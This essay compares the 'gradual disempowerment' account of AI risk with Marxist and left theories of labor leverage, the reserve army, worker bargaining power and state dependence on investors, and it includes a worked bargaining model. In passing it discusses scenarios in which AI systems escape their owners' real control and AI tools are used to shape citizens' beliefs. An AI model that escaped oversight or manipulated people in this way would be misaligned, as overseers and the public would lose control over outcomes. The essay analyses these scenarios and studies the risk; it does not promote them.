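# Gradual disempowerment and the critique of capitalism: does one argument extend the other or replace it?

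## The two arguments and the question between them

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the idea its usual form in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk mostly dealt with machines that seize power abruptly or people who use them to attack others. *Gradual Disempowerment* instead describes a process in which firms, ministries and audiences find AI cheaper or better than people in one role after another, and those that keep relying on people lose to those that switch. After enough of these substitutions, very little that matters depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues presented a shorter version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from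 Gradual Disempowerment*.

The anticapitalist critique is much older. It is a family of arguments, Marxist and other, that private ownership of the means of production (land, factories, machines and now data centers) gives owners power over everyone who must work for them. Writers in this tradition have long held that workers gain power when employers need them and lose it when machines can do their work, so much of the 2025 paper will be familiar to a socialist. But the paper is about humans losing power to AI, where a socialist would expect workers to be losing it to the people who own the AI. It is not obvious whether this makes the paper's argument a wider version of the old one or a different argument that replaces it.

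### The case for gradual disempowerment

The case rests on six claims. Slightly simplified, and in the order in which Kulveit and colleagues make them, they are:

1. Large social systems such as governments and markets respond to what people do, and they are "fairly aligned" with people: by and large they reward and produce what people want. Nothing guarantees this.
2. Two things keep the systems that way. People steer them explicitly, for instance by voting and buying, and the systems also rely on human labor and thought to run at all.
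3. If the systems come to rely less on human labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can aggravate trouble in the rest.
6. If they drift far enough, and together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive.

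None of this requires AI systems to rebel or even disobey. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six authors, made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. He thinks that even if AI systems faithfully follow whoever runs them, societies might still head toward outcomes that nobody wants, probably "growth for growth's sake".

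The comparison depends mostly on the difference between steering a system and being necessary to it. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues uses the example of coffee. Someone who buys a cup steers the economy explicitly, by giving cafés, roasters, shippers and growers a reason to supply more. But those businesses also need people to pick, ship, roast and pour the coffee, and this need benefits people whether or not anyone intends it to. Pickers and baristas have to be alive, reasonably healthy and willing to turn up, and they earn wages, which they spend on things of their own. The paper calls this implicit alignment, meaning that institutions serve people because they depend on them.

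A firm that grows, ships and brews its coffee with machines loses no output if its former workers fall ill or quit. People can still exert explicit influence through purchases and votes, but purchases require income, which most people get from wages. The loss of implicit alignment therefore weakens explicit influence too. The authors add that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to see because nobody has ever lived without it. That is a fair point, but it leaves their argument with only partial comparisons to draw on. The closest is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by rents such as oil revenue and little by taxes on its citizens. Duvenaud's example is Saudi Arabia, where the well-connected hold make-work jobs and have very little room for politics.

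He applies the same reasoning to Western governments, arguing that they have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property turned out to be the best recipe for growth. In his words, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Read strictly, this sets only a lower limit on how well a state treats its people, and Cambodia, which he names as perhaps the worst case, shows how low that limit can be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, makes a similar point about dictators, who had to keep people alive and able to produce and fight but otherwise did largely as they pleased. Mowshowitz agrees with nearly everything in the paper, but he thinks it overstates how well existing institutions are aligned with people. In his view, they are often terrible at giving people what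 they want, and people get by because there is so much surplus to waste. The paper's phrase, "fairly aligned", is already modest, and a footnote on justice qualifies it further.

The standard economic reason to doubt that people would become unnecessary is comparative advantage. A worker who is worse than a machine at everything can still be worth hiring for something, because the machine's time is more valuable elsewhere. Duvenaud accepts the principle but replies that the gain from hiring people may not justify the trouble. He compares future workers to 12-year-olds, whom firms would not want to employ even at a dollar an hour. Competition would then push employers to replace people, even where they would rather not. Once a machine operates more safely than a surgeon, for example, a hospital that keeps the surgeon looks reckless. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, accepted the end point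 but thought that mass unemployment could take quite a while to arrive. The argument doesn't depend on when this happens, but it does assume machines that are much better than people at almost everything.

Clickbait is a more everyday example of the claim about bad incentives. Viewers partly regret the time they spend on it, and producers know they are making clickbait, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses the audience. Giving every producer an obedient AI does not change the reward for clickbait, but it makes them all better at earning it.

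The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute, by what people lose. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable, even richer than today, while their share of wealth and influence shrinks relative to that of the AI-run part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need to live. The distinction also applies to politics and culture. A government can keep its citizens comfortable while ignoring them, or it can stop providing for them altogether. Human taste can become a minority influence on what culture circulates long before that culture seriously harms people.

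Duvenaud sketches how the relative kind might turn into the absolute kind. For a long time most goods and services get cheaper, and hardly anyone has a reason to put more pressure on people. But after enough doublings of the machine economy, some basic resource such as land or energy runs short, and using an acre to house one family starts to look like a criminal waste. He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small rent forever. This is a large concession, because the relative version follows fairly directly from the six claims, while the step to extinction needs further assumptions about scarcity and about who would enforce property rights by then.

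According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, people may fail to notice and stop their loss of influence because the economy, the state and culture weaken one another's defenses against it. Suppose a government tries to protect jobs by law. Firms that profit from automation can spend money to influence policy and public opinion, and each success brings them more money. Meanwhile, the government comes to depend on taxes on AI profits instead of wages, which gives it less reason to care whether citizens have a voice. It may also have AI tools for influencing what citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organize. Duvenaud adds that foresight may not be enough. He says that everyone could see a war coming in 1914, and that the efforts to prevent it helped to cause it.

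Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in this story runs in the same direction. Each change makes the next one easier and meets no resistance, although people have often resisted technological change in the past. The objection is a little unfair to the authors, who do consider resistance and give reasons for expecting it to fail. But their reasons are general, and they don't examine which groups might resist or what each could do.

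### The critique of capitalism

The left's argument begins with ownership. In the classical view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism*, capitalists control the means of production, and everyone else must sell them their labor power, the capacity to work, in order to live. Marx called this condition a "double freedom". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) explains that no lord can order workers to work for him, but they own nothing to live on, so they have to work for somebody. Competition forces each capitalist to keep wages down and bring in labor-saving machines. The machines put some people out of work, which weakens the bargaining position of the rest, and they reduce employers' need for specialized skill. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a paper that applies Marxist studies of the workplace to the design of computer systems, recounts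 how workers lost bargaining power when they could no longer monopolize expertise. Governments tend to adapt to what capitalists want because they depend on private investment for the taxes that pay for their policies. The socialist remedy is to bring most of the means of production under social, democratic control.

Gradual disempowerment and the critique of capitalism both trace ordinary people's influence to their usefulness, and in both, competition drives firms to adopt machines that make people less useful, whatever any single manager would prefer. Some writers move from one argument to the other without marking the change. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, argues that AI could corrode liberal democracy merely by amplifying existing trends, above all the concentration of capital, without any malfunction or malign actor, a claim consistent with either argument. But Kulveit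 and colleagues start from institutions that serve people fairly well and may stop doing so, while a Marxist starts from an economy that already sets one class over another and would ask which people it has been serving.

### Four questions that separate the two readings

On the extension reading, gradual disempowerment is the left's argument about labor leverage, applied to more institutions and more people. Labor leverage is the power people have over employers and governments because they can withhold work or cooperation that those institutions need. On the displacement reading, the newer argument replaces conflict between classes with conflict between humans and machines. Both readings are hard to test when stated this broadly, but they differ more clearly on four questions.

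| Question | Extension reading | Displacement reading |
|---|---|---|
| What makes institutions serve people? | People can withhold work and cooperation, from states as well as from employers | Institutions suit human beings in general for as long as they run on human beings, and nobody has to bargain |
| Who loses? | Everyone who lives by work, to the few who own or command AI | Humanity, owners included, to AI systems |
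| What drives the loss? | Competition for profit among private owners | The growing ability of AI, and competition of every kind, whoever owns the machines |
| What should change? | Who owns AI and who has a say over it | How much AI may do and decide |

The two traditions come closest on what makes institutions serve people. Kulveit and colleagues count strikes and unions among the forms of leverage that would lose their force. Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters much, and says the powerful are restrained by what people could do to them, whether by striking, voting, rebelling or simply not being around to do the work. Duvenaud says he would not be very scared of a machine government that still found people indispensable, but would be much more scared of a human government that did not. Socialists reason similarly about the state, but conclude that it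 looks after capitalists, because it needs their investment.

Leverage in the left's sense still differs from implicit alignment, because it is something people use, or threaten to use, against someone who would rather they didn't. Implicit alignment works even when workers do nothing, since the coffee firm needs healthy pickers whether or not they have ever thought of striking. Left theorists have closely studied how the need for workers turns into power for workers, but the 2025 paper largely leaves this out.

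People who accept the mechanism still disagree about who loses. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that states lose their incentive to serve citizens whose labor has no economic value, and he thinks this could let a small number of capital owners, executives and officials take power. Such power concentration fits the extension reading, although the officials on his list are not a class of owners. Mowshowitz thinks the owners will lose as well, but says the paper needs an extra premise to show this, that AI systems will not stay under their owners' real control. Owners who let their systems act on their own will outcompete owners who insist on supervising them. With that premise added, the division between winners and losers no longer follows class.

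Duvenaud rejects the description of the argument that the displacement reading relies on. When Wiblin suggested that the argument emphasized human versus AI control, Duvenaud answered that it was about how well existing institutions are aligned. He said the contest is between the odd, particular things people value, such as children's laughter or the family farm, and whatever wins under unrestrained competition, so the opponent he described was neither a class nor machines.

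An argument that blames no one can still be a critique of capitalism, even though many people associate the left with blaming capitalists. For Marx, competition forces capitalists to accumulate and mechanize, and one present-day strand of the critique describes impersonal domination, in which market forces rule people's lives without anyone intending it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) explicitly locates the danger in capitalism and quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers", which he blames on the capitalist system and not on AI. Besides the absence of a culprit, the displacement reading needs the claim that rivalry between states, armies or cultures would push people aside even if no one owned AI privately, or that AI's abilities push people aside by themselves. Jedlička finds something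 like the second claim in the gradual scenarios, which he calls technologically deterministic because society slides toward catastrophe in them with little role for conflict between social groups.

Each answer loosely suggests a different remedy. If the problem is private ownership, the remedy is to change the owner, and a firm or fund under democratic control could continue automating. If the problem is reliance on AI itself, a publicly owned system that made people unnecessary would be no safer than a private one, and the remedy is to protect the human role in work and decisions. Kulveit and colleagues' proposals include both a tax on AI revenues and limits on AI autonomy, so they do not fit neatly with either answer.

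One can also accept some of the four answers without the others. Mowshowitz, much as a trade unionist might, explains people's present influence by what they could refuse to do, but disagrees entirely with the left about who loses. Davidson keeps the mechanism, but in his account humans are still in charge at the end. Someone could also believe that capitalist competition makes every human lose, including owners, and that social ownership is the way out. That person would extend the left's argument about the cause and the cure but replace its account of who loses.

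## How left theory explains the power of people who are needed

Being needed does not by itself give people power. Women and children did most of the work in the cotton mills of England's Industrial Revolution, yet their employers paid them a small fraction of what the male artisans before them had earned. These wages were too low to live on, according to Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI*. Much left theory tries to explain what else people need in order to benefit from an employer's dependence on them.

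In *Recovering Our Power*, the political theorist Corey Robin writes that the left began in the eighteenth century to dream of "one lever of power that can bring the social organism to a stop". The lever works because the people at the top need it. Robin's examples include the French monarchy and the patriarchal family as well as the factory, so the idea covered more than wages from the start. This gives some support to the view that the gradual disempowerment argument extends the critique of capitalism. But the best-developed version of the idea, which begins with Marx, concerns workers and strikes.

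### Marx on machines and the reserve army

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx first presents the machine as the worker's competitor. The division of labor has often left workers with nothing to sell but their skill with one tool. Once a machine handles the tool, nobody will buy that skill, and Marx compares the worker to paper money that a government has withdrawn from circulation. Some of these workers are ruined along with their trade. Others crowd into the jobs that are easiest to enter and drive down wages there, which also hurts people whose work no machine can do.

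Economists of the time found some comfort in how slowly machines replaced workers. Marx replied that slow replacement only prolongs the misery of those who compete with the machine. The English hand-loom weavers declined over several decades, and some families lived for long periods on 2½ pence a day.

Marx also calls machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes". He claims that one could write a whole history of inventions since 1830 whose sole purpose was to arm employers against revolts. His best evidence is the testimony of James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who told a government commission that he brought in self-acting tools after the engineers' strikes of 1851. He cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably. The testimony supports Marx on the motive, but "sole purpose" overstates it, because a manufacturer who could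 save that much on wages had a reason to buy the tools even without a strike.

If strikes do hasten mechanization, workers who strike help destroy their own leverage. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system whom Marx quotes, warned workers of this, though a few pages earlier he had written that the system would have grown even faster without their resistance.

Marx objected to how capital used machines, not to the machines themselves. He describes two centuries of riots against machinery and remarks that workers needed time and experience "to distinguish between machinery and its employment by capital". He would probably have thought that the displacement reading repeats the rioters' mistake. Still, the riots had some effect. An imperial edict of 1685 banned the ribbon loom throughout Germany, and Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765.

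The economists also answered that machines free up capital, which then employs the workers they displaced. Marx's counterexample is a carpet factory that employs 100 workers at £30 a year each and spends another £3,000 on raw material. The owner dismisses 50 workers and spends the £1,500 he saves on machinery. He still spends £6,000 in total, so he has no money left to hire anyone. If the machinery had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would have paid for about 16 of the 50.

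The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out how demand grows when carpets get cheaper. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, cites evidence that jobs in a mechanizing industry tend to rise and then fall. Cheaper cloth at first sells so well that the mills hire more people, and they shed workers only once customers have most of the cloth they want. Marx's figures for the cotton industry of the United Kingdom are consistent with this. Employment rose from 379,213 in 1857 to 451,569 in 1861, then fell to 401,064 in 1868, while the number of spindles kept growing. Marx stresses the fall, but the mills employed more people in 1868 than in 1857, and the American Civil War had disrupted their cotton supply in between.

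Marx calls people who lose their jobs to machines, and those whom a growing economy never employs, the industrial reserve army. This reserve lowers wages even in jobs no machine can do, because people without work compete for those jobs and the employed accept longer hours and worse terms. When the employed work longer, employers need fewer workers, and the reserve grows. In a boom the reserve shrinks and wages rise, until employers respond. Between 1849 and 1859, war, railways and mines drew laborers away from the farms of Wiltshire, and the weekly wage there rose from 7 to 8 shillings. Farmers brought in more machines, and soon there were too many laborers again.

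Marx's argument about the reserve army of the unemployed doesn't depend on his further claim that only human labor creates value, but it does assume that employers still have a use for the unemployed. Industry moved in cycles, and in each upswing employers needed spare workers they could move into new lines of production at short notice. They could therefore hire from the reserve as well as use it to threaten everyone with a job. If AI allowed firms to meet rising orders by renting more computing power, they would no longer need this reserve. People without work would then be in a worse position than the one Marx described, because employers would not expect to need them later.

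### Where workers' power comes from

These chapters of *Capital* explain how workers lose leverage better than they explain why some groups have much more of it than others. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000) distinguished two kinds of worker power, using terms that later writers have adopted. Structural power comes simply from workers' location in the economic system, such as in a tight labor market or a key industry. Associational power comes from forming collective organizations, above all unions and parties, but also works councils and sometimes community groups. A nurse in a town with too few nurses has structural power even if she belongs to no such organization, because she can leave.

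Beverly Silver, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, further divided structural power into marketplace and workplace bargaining power, as she explained in the Jacobin interview *Workers of the World* (2016). Marketplace bargaining power depends on how easily employers can find other workers, so it falls when unemployment is high. Workplace bargaining power depends on how much else stops when one group of workers stops. A strike at one supplier of windshield-wiper parts can halt an entire car company that keeps no spare parts in stock. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell has made a similar argument about coal miners, whose hold over energy supplies weakened with the move to oil.

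The same change can reduce one kind of power and increase the other. Assembly lines took the skill out of car making, so workers were no longer scarce, but the lines also made each stage of production depend on the one before. A summary of Silver's book, published on the British socialist site rs21, gives the example of the strikes at General Motors in 1936 and 1937. Unemployment was high and unions were weak, so the workers had little marketplace power, but a small group could stop the work of thousands. Auto workers in Brazil, South Africa and South Korea later repeated the pattern. *Workers' power under global capitalism* (Selwyn, 2007), a review of the book, reports that real industrial wages in São Paulo rose by an average of 10 percent a year from 1985 to 1989, even though unemployment was rising and the government was carrying out an austerity program.

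Silver believes that workplace power has increased over the long run, contrary to the usual story about globalization. In an essay on the website Films For Action, *Struggles at the Point of Production*, she describes how a strike at one parts factory in 2010 soon shut down all of Honda's operations in China. She also notes that Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, resigned in February 2011 when Suez Canal workers went on strike. The army was abandoning Mubarak at the same time, so the strike may have mattered less than she implies. Her examples also come from workplaces that still relied on people at critical points, and her optimism depends on her claim that the complete removal of human labor from production "remains elusive".

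Employers can also weaken workers without fully automating their work. The American Marxist Harry Braverman, whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) is the subject of the Monthly Review article, studied the management methods of Frederick Winslow Taylor. Taylor wanted managers to collect skilled workers' knowledge, plan the work themselves and assign small, closely specified tasks. Lower-paid workers could then run the machines. A firm that reorganizes this way still needs workers but no longer depends on the particular ones it employs.

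### A worked bargain

A simple calculation shows how these kinds of power fit together. Suppose a firm and its workers produce output worth 100 when they cooperate. If they fail to agree, the workers can get 20 elsewhere, and the firm can still produce a share *f* of the output without them, using machines or replacements. Agreement is then worth 100 − 20 − 100*f* more to the two sides together than disagreement. If they split that gain equally, workers receive what they could have had anyway plus half the gain:

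pay = 20 + ½(100 − 20 − 100*f*)

The table shows the result, along with what happens if workers can get only 10 elsewhere.

| Share of output the firm can produce without its workers (*f*) | Pay if workers can get 20 elsewhere | Pay if workers can get 10 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.9 | no agreement | 10 |

When *f* reaches 0.8, pay is 20, which is what the workers could get by leaving. They still add a fifth of the output, but that fifth is worth no more than their alternative, so they lose their bargaining power before automation is complete. Pay starts to fall as soon as the firm can credibly threaten to replace them, even if it isn't running the machines, because *f* measures what the firm could produce without its workers.

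This result depends on the alternative staying at 20, but the alternative will fall if other employers are automating too. If it falls to 10, workers are still worth hiring at *f* = 0.8, but their pay is 15, less than the 20 they could once have got by leaving. With no alternative, pay would fall steadily as *f* rose and reach zero only at *f* = 1. Automation in a single firm can therefore end people's leverage there while leaving them reasonably well off, whereas automation across the economy may keep many of them in work on very poor terms.

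Silver's distinction fits the formula fairly well. Marketplace power raises what workers can get elsewhere, and workplace power lowers *f*, sometimes below zero. If a stoppage ends the workers' own output and costs the firm another 50 in idle plants, *f* is −0.5 and pay is 85. In the standard model of a competitive labor market, there is nothing to bargain over, because workers who dislike an offer soon find a similar job at a similar wage and employers replace them just as easily. *Inequality and the Labor Market* points out that the term "bargaining power" does not appear in that model.

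The formula leaves out a great deal, above all organization and law. It also assumes that the gain from agreement is split equally. If a strong union could win three quarters of that gain, pay would be 80 at *f* = 0 and 42.5 at *f* = 0.5, but still only 20 at *f* = 0.8, where there is no gain to share.

Law can change the other numbers. An unemployment benefit that raised the workers' alternative to 40 would lift pay at *f* = 0.5 from 35 to 45, but the firm would stop hiring at *f* = 0.6 instead of 0.8. A ban on replacing strikers would lower *f* itself. Michigan's governor did not order troops to clear the General Motors plants, which the formula does not account for. It also leaves out the price of the machines, any extra customers that cheaper goods attract, and the possibility that employers raise *f* because workers have been striking, as Nasmyth did.

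It also treats the workers as one party that can withdraw all its labor at once. A single worker whom the firm can replace tomorrow faces an *f* close to 1, even if the workforce as a whole faces an *f* of 0. Unless people can act together, most of the leverage in the first row of the table goes unused.

Silver, however, told Jacobin that workers have often exercised structural power without unions. She gave the example of China, where independent unions are illegal but a wave of unrest brought better minimum-wage laws and working conditions. Scarce workers can also win something by quitting one at a time, but the Chinese strikers stopped work together, which is a kind of organization. Selwyn complains that Silver's book contains little about union strategy. The complaint is fair, because structural power only shows what workers could win.

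The same reasoning applies to implicit alignment. The coffee business in Kulveit and colleagues' example needs healthy pickers, but if ten people are waiting for every job, it can let its current pickers wear out and hire others. Its need for labor protects the individual picker only if replacements are scarce or something stops the company from hiring them.

### Why employers resist full employment

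In 1943, governments had recently learned that they could maintain full employment through public spending. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki argued that year, in "Political Aspects of Full Employment", that business leaders would oppose this policy even though it brought them more customers, because the threat of dismissal counts for little when workers can readily find another job. In the worked bargain, raising the workers' alternative from 20 to 40 lifts pay at *f* = 0 from 60 to 70 but reduces what a worker loses by being fired from 40 to 30. *Rediscovering Kalecki* looks back on the article in The Political Quarterly, the journal that first published it.

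Kalecki expected profits to be higher than usual under full employment, because people in work would spend more. He thought business leaders would resist it anyway, since they valued discipline in the factories and political stability more than the extra profit. His argument is therefore about power, and only partly about money. It also explains why employers might tolerate public spending in a slump but object if it continued. Sawyer (2023), in *Political Aspects of Full Employment*, counts resistance to prolonged full employment, particularly from business and finance, among the main ideas of Kalecki's article.

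Many Western countries came close to full employment in the 1950s and 1960s, which suggests that Kalecki underestimated how long employers would tolerate it. The 1980s fit his theory better. Alan Budd, an economic adviser to Margaret Thatcher, wondered in 1992 whether her government's fight against inflation was really meant to weaken workers. *When Exclusion Replaces Exploitation* quotes him as saying that the policy "re-created a reserve army of labor" and had allowed high profits ever since. Budd was voicing a suspicion about other people's motives, which is weak evidence of a plan, but the effect on bargaining would have been the same whatever the motive.

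Kalecki also considered fascism, under which governments kept people employed while suppressing their organizations. Employers still needed workers but had little to fear from them. This suggests that workers are not guaranteed decent treatment just because the economy needs them.

Left writers therefore treat leverage as power against owners. When pay is 60 in the bargaining example, the firm keeps 40 and would prefer to keep more. The workers get 60 because they can refuse to work for less. A Marxist would see this as a truce that lasts as long as the workers can enforce it, while someone who looked only at the pay might call the firm "fairly aligned" with its workers, to use Kulveit and colleagues' phrase. Selwyn says much the same about governments, comparing a state that guarantees workers' benefits to a jailer who guarantees prisoners' few rights.

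Wright proposes that capitalists do best when workers are completely disorganized, do worse as workers gain strength, and begin to do better again once that strength passes some threshold. A strong labor movement can help employers solve problems they cannot solve separately, such as training enough skilled workers, and its members may accept new technology more readily because their jobs are secure. Wright calls the result a positive class compromise. The two sides cooperate, but only because workers have become strong enough to make it worthwhile. If AI reduced that strength, employers could move back toward the arrangement that suits them best, a disorganized workforce.

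### Why governments need investors

The left argues that governments depend on private investors, much as the account of gradual disempowerment says they depend on citizens. The American sociologist Fred Block set out this argument in a 1977 essay that Jacobin republished as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (2020). Block wanted to explain why governments protect capitalists' interests even when capitalists don't run them. He argued that officials need a growing economy because it brings jobs, tax revenue and votes. Growth depends on private investment, and owners invest when they expect to make a profit. If a reform alarms them, they invest less, jobs and tax revenue fall, and the government is soon in trouble. Officials who foresee this abandon the reform, except in unusual circumstances such as a war or a depression.

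Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Doesn’t Rule — But It’s Got Veto Power* (2021), an article about Block's essay, emphasizes that capitalists need not be particularly organized to get what they want, which gives them a major advantage over workers. An owner who loses confidence invests less, others do the same for their own reasons, and the combined effect puts pressure on the government without anyone having to lobby or conspire. Workers have to organize, because one who stops work alone gets fired.

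The argument is weaker than it looks if a government can choose its taxes carefully. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to test it and concluded that it is false in a static sense. With appropriate taxes and transfers, virtually any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment. For instance, a tax on owners' consumption need not discourage them from investing if it exempts what they reinvest. This result applies to taxes already in place. Owners who expect a reform can hold back investment or move it abroad before the law takes effect, and the government may lose power in the meantime. On this view, investors' power depends more on timing and expectations than on a fixed limit to redistribution.

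States have also needed ordinary people, most obviously to fight. In both world wars, governments relied on workers to serve as soldiers and to make everything from weapons to boots. Silver told Jacobin that patriotism alone could not secure their cooperation for long, so governments extended rights and welfare too. The two largest peaks of labor unrest in the twentieth century came immediately after the world wars, and unrest was lowest during the fighting. Workers therefore pressed their claims hardest after the state's most urgent need had passed, which complicates the idea of a simple exchange of service for rights. Silver thinks the connection between service and rights has since broken. After soldiers refused to go on fighting in Vietnam, the United States ended mass conscription and came to depend more on drones and other advanced weapons.

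A state that depends on both investors and citizens has to balance their interests. If AI took over work and war, the state would depend less on citizens, but if it left investment in private hands, it would need investors as much as before. The left's theory of the state therefore predicts that policy would shift toward owners, even if no AI system held power of its own. The theory predicts much less about a state that owned the machines itself and needed neither group.

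### Doubts about labor as the base of politics

Long before current AI, some on the left came to doubt that workers would keep the power this theory attributes to them. The Swedish sociologist Göran Therborn writes in *Class in the 21st Century* that the twentieth century was "clearly the age of the working class", because people without property became a major and lasting political force for the first time. On that description, labor's political strength belongs to a particular period and can end with it.

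The French philosopher André Gorz thought workers were already losing this power in 1980, when he published *Farewell to the Working Class*. He argued that automation was shrinking the industrial workforce and that fewer people drew power or identity from their jobs. He looked instead to a "non-class" of people in temporary, part-time or no work, and he wanted society to shorten working hours and share out the remaining work. He was less successful at finding a new source of power for this group. People without stable work may have excellent reasons to want change, but they have little labour to withhold.

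The British Marxist Chris Harman rejected the idea of a farewell to the working class. He put the core of the world's working class at perhaps 2 billion people, a third of humanity, and said it existed "as never before". That is good evidence against the view that workers have disappeared, but it doesn't show how much power they have, since a very large class can have very little leverage if its members are easy to replace. Harman also followed Marx in distinguishing a class that merely exists from one that is conscious of its interests and acts on them.

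Other writers ask what happens to people whom capital barely employs or does not employ at all. They call these people surplus populations, extending Marx's term for the reserve army. Moraitis sets out the main positions in *Secular Immiseration*. Many economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others think automation can eventually make demand for labor stagnate or fall. Aaron Benanav and others blame slow economic growth more than machines, and they expect underemployment, meaning insecure and badly paid work, instead of mass unemployment. Moraitis accepts their description but traces the slow growth to rising productivity itself. The worked bargain also produces underemployment when everyone's alternatives get worse together.

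The idea that an economy could flourish without most of its people is closer to the English economist David Ricardo's worries than to Marx's. Liu argues that Marx thought very high technological unemployment unlikely under capitalism, because displaced workers become so cheap that employers find ways to use them and have less reason to buy expensive machines. That would no longer hold if AI cost less than the food and shelter a worker needs. Ricardo took the danger more seriously. He saw that profits and rents could rise while the part of national output that pays wages did not, and he thought displaced workers might depend on whether the rich hired servants or fought wars.

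Cowan, Campbell and Kalb (2023), in *Theorizing peripheral labor*, dispute the idea that surplus populations are surplus. They argue that people who scrape by in informal economies are an integral, often hidden, part of how capital makes its profits. If they are right, many people who look unnecessary still have some leverage in principle. However, hidden workers are hard to organize, and those who profit from their work may not employ them directly. The argument that capital depends on these workers does not explain how they could use that dependence.

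Silver takes the excluded more seriously than Harman does and is more hopeful about workers than Gorz is. In her essay on Films For Action, she distinguishes people who can impose heavy costs where they work from people who "only have the power to disrupt peace in the streets". She thinks Marx was optimistic partly because he assumed that both groups would live in the same households and fight together, whereas citizenship, race and gender have often divided them. She told Jacobin that the major successful waves of labor unrest combined both kinds of power. Protests by unemployed workers strengthened the strikes at General Motors, and the canal strike strengthened the crowds in Cairo. Gradual disempowerment would leave almost everyone with only the power to protest in the streets, and in none of Silver's successful cases was that power enough by itself.

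## Does the newer argument generalize the older one?

People outside the left now make the labor-leverage argument too. Butterick begins a discussion of liberal democracy with a remark by "a certain AI CEO". This was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, speaking to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He said democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value", and he thought things would become "kind of scary" without that leverage.

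Amodei gave a longer version in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which separates this danger from AI systems seizing power and from governments using force on their citizens. He worries that a few very rich people could effectively control government policy once everyone else has lost their economic leverage. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 percent of American GDP in his day, and Amodei calculates that Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, already exceeds that share. His account of who loses power to whom is closer to Marx's than to that of Kulveit and colleagues, but his remedies include more philanthropy, which Marx would not have proposed.

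### Premise by premise

Amodei, Marx, and Kulveit and colleagues all accept that institutions make concessions to people they depend on. The two traditions complete the argument differently.

| Premise | Critique of capitalism | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Who depends on people? | Employers, and governments that need workers and soldiers | Whole economies, every branch of the state, and culture |
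| What do people supply? | Mainly labor | Labor, taxes, military service, voluntary compliance, purchases and attention |
| How does dependence help them? | They withhold their labor or threaten to, usually together | Institutions that harm the people they run on do worse, even if nobody threatens anything |
| Who is on the other side? | Owners, who gain what workers lose | Nobody in particular |
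| What ends the dependence? | Machines replace some workers and weaken the rest | AI replaces nearly everyone in nearly every role |

Extending the argument from employers to states is mostly a true generalization. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have relied on citizens to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes and fight. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this reliance helped make states more inclusive, and they count public education and wider voting rights among its results. They add that keeping order and collecting taxes depend on most people complying without being forced. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. A conscript who deserts or a clerk who deliberately loses files withholds something the state needs, much as a striker withholds labor from an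 employer. Robin's examples of the monarchy and the family suggest that the left has applied the idea outside the factory before.

But taking taxes into account changes who has the leverage. Butterick notes that in 2023 the United States government got 48 percent of its revenue from income taxes and 36 percent from payroll taxes, which makes it look heavily dependent on workers. But the top 1 percent of earners pay about 40 percent of federal income tax. A government that looked after people in proportion to the tax it needed from them would look after the rich first. Fred Block concluded roughly the same about investors.

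Dependence on soldiers is selective too. Kulveit and colleagues say that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it draws its security forces, but rulers can choose that part. Bahrain's monarchy, for example, has long recruited Sunni police officers from Pakistan and elsewhere to help it control a mostly Shia citizenry.

The mechanism is different for culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread and have so far needed human hosts. A useful recipe spreads because it feeds people. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear when those communities lose out to others. Selection therefore gives people some protection, though Kulveit and colleagues call it far from perfect. People can refuse to watch a film or join a cult, but selection would favor less harmful beliefs even if nobody refused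 anything, so this protection is hard to describe as leverage.

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses the same mechanism in its account of the economy and the state, where it has the role that organization has for the left. Marx doubted that employers would look after workers merely because they needed them healthy. In his chapter on the working day, he calls capital "reckless of the health or length of life of the labourer" unless society compels it to act otherwise. A mill owner who worked children to exhaustion got all of the extra output, while all employers shared the cost of a worn-out workforce years later. Owners who would have preferred shorter hours could not afford to introduce them before their competitors did. An economy can therefore depend on healthy workers without giving any one firm enough reason to keep its own workers healthy.

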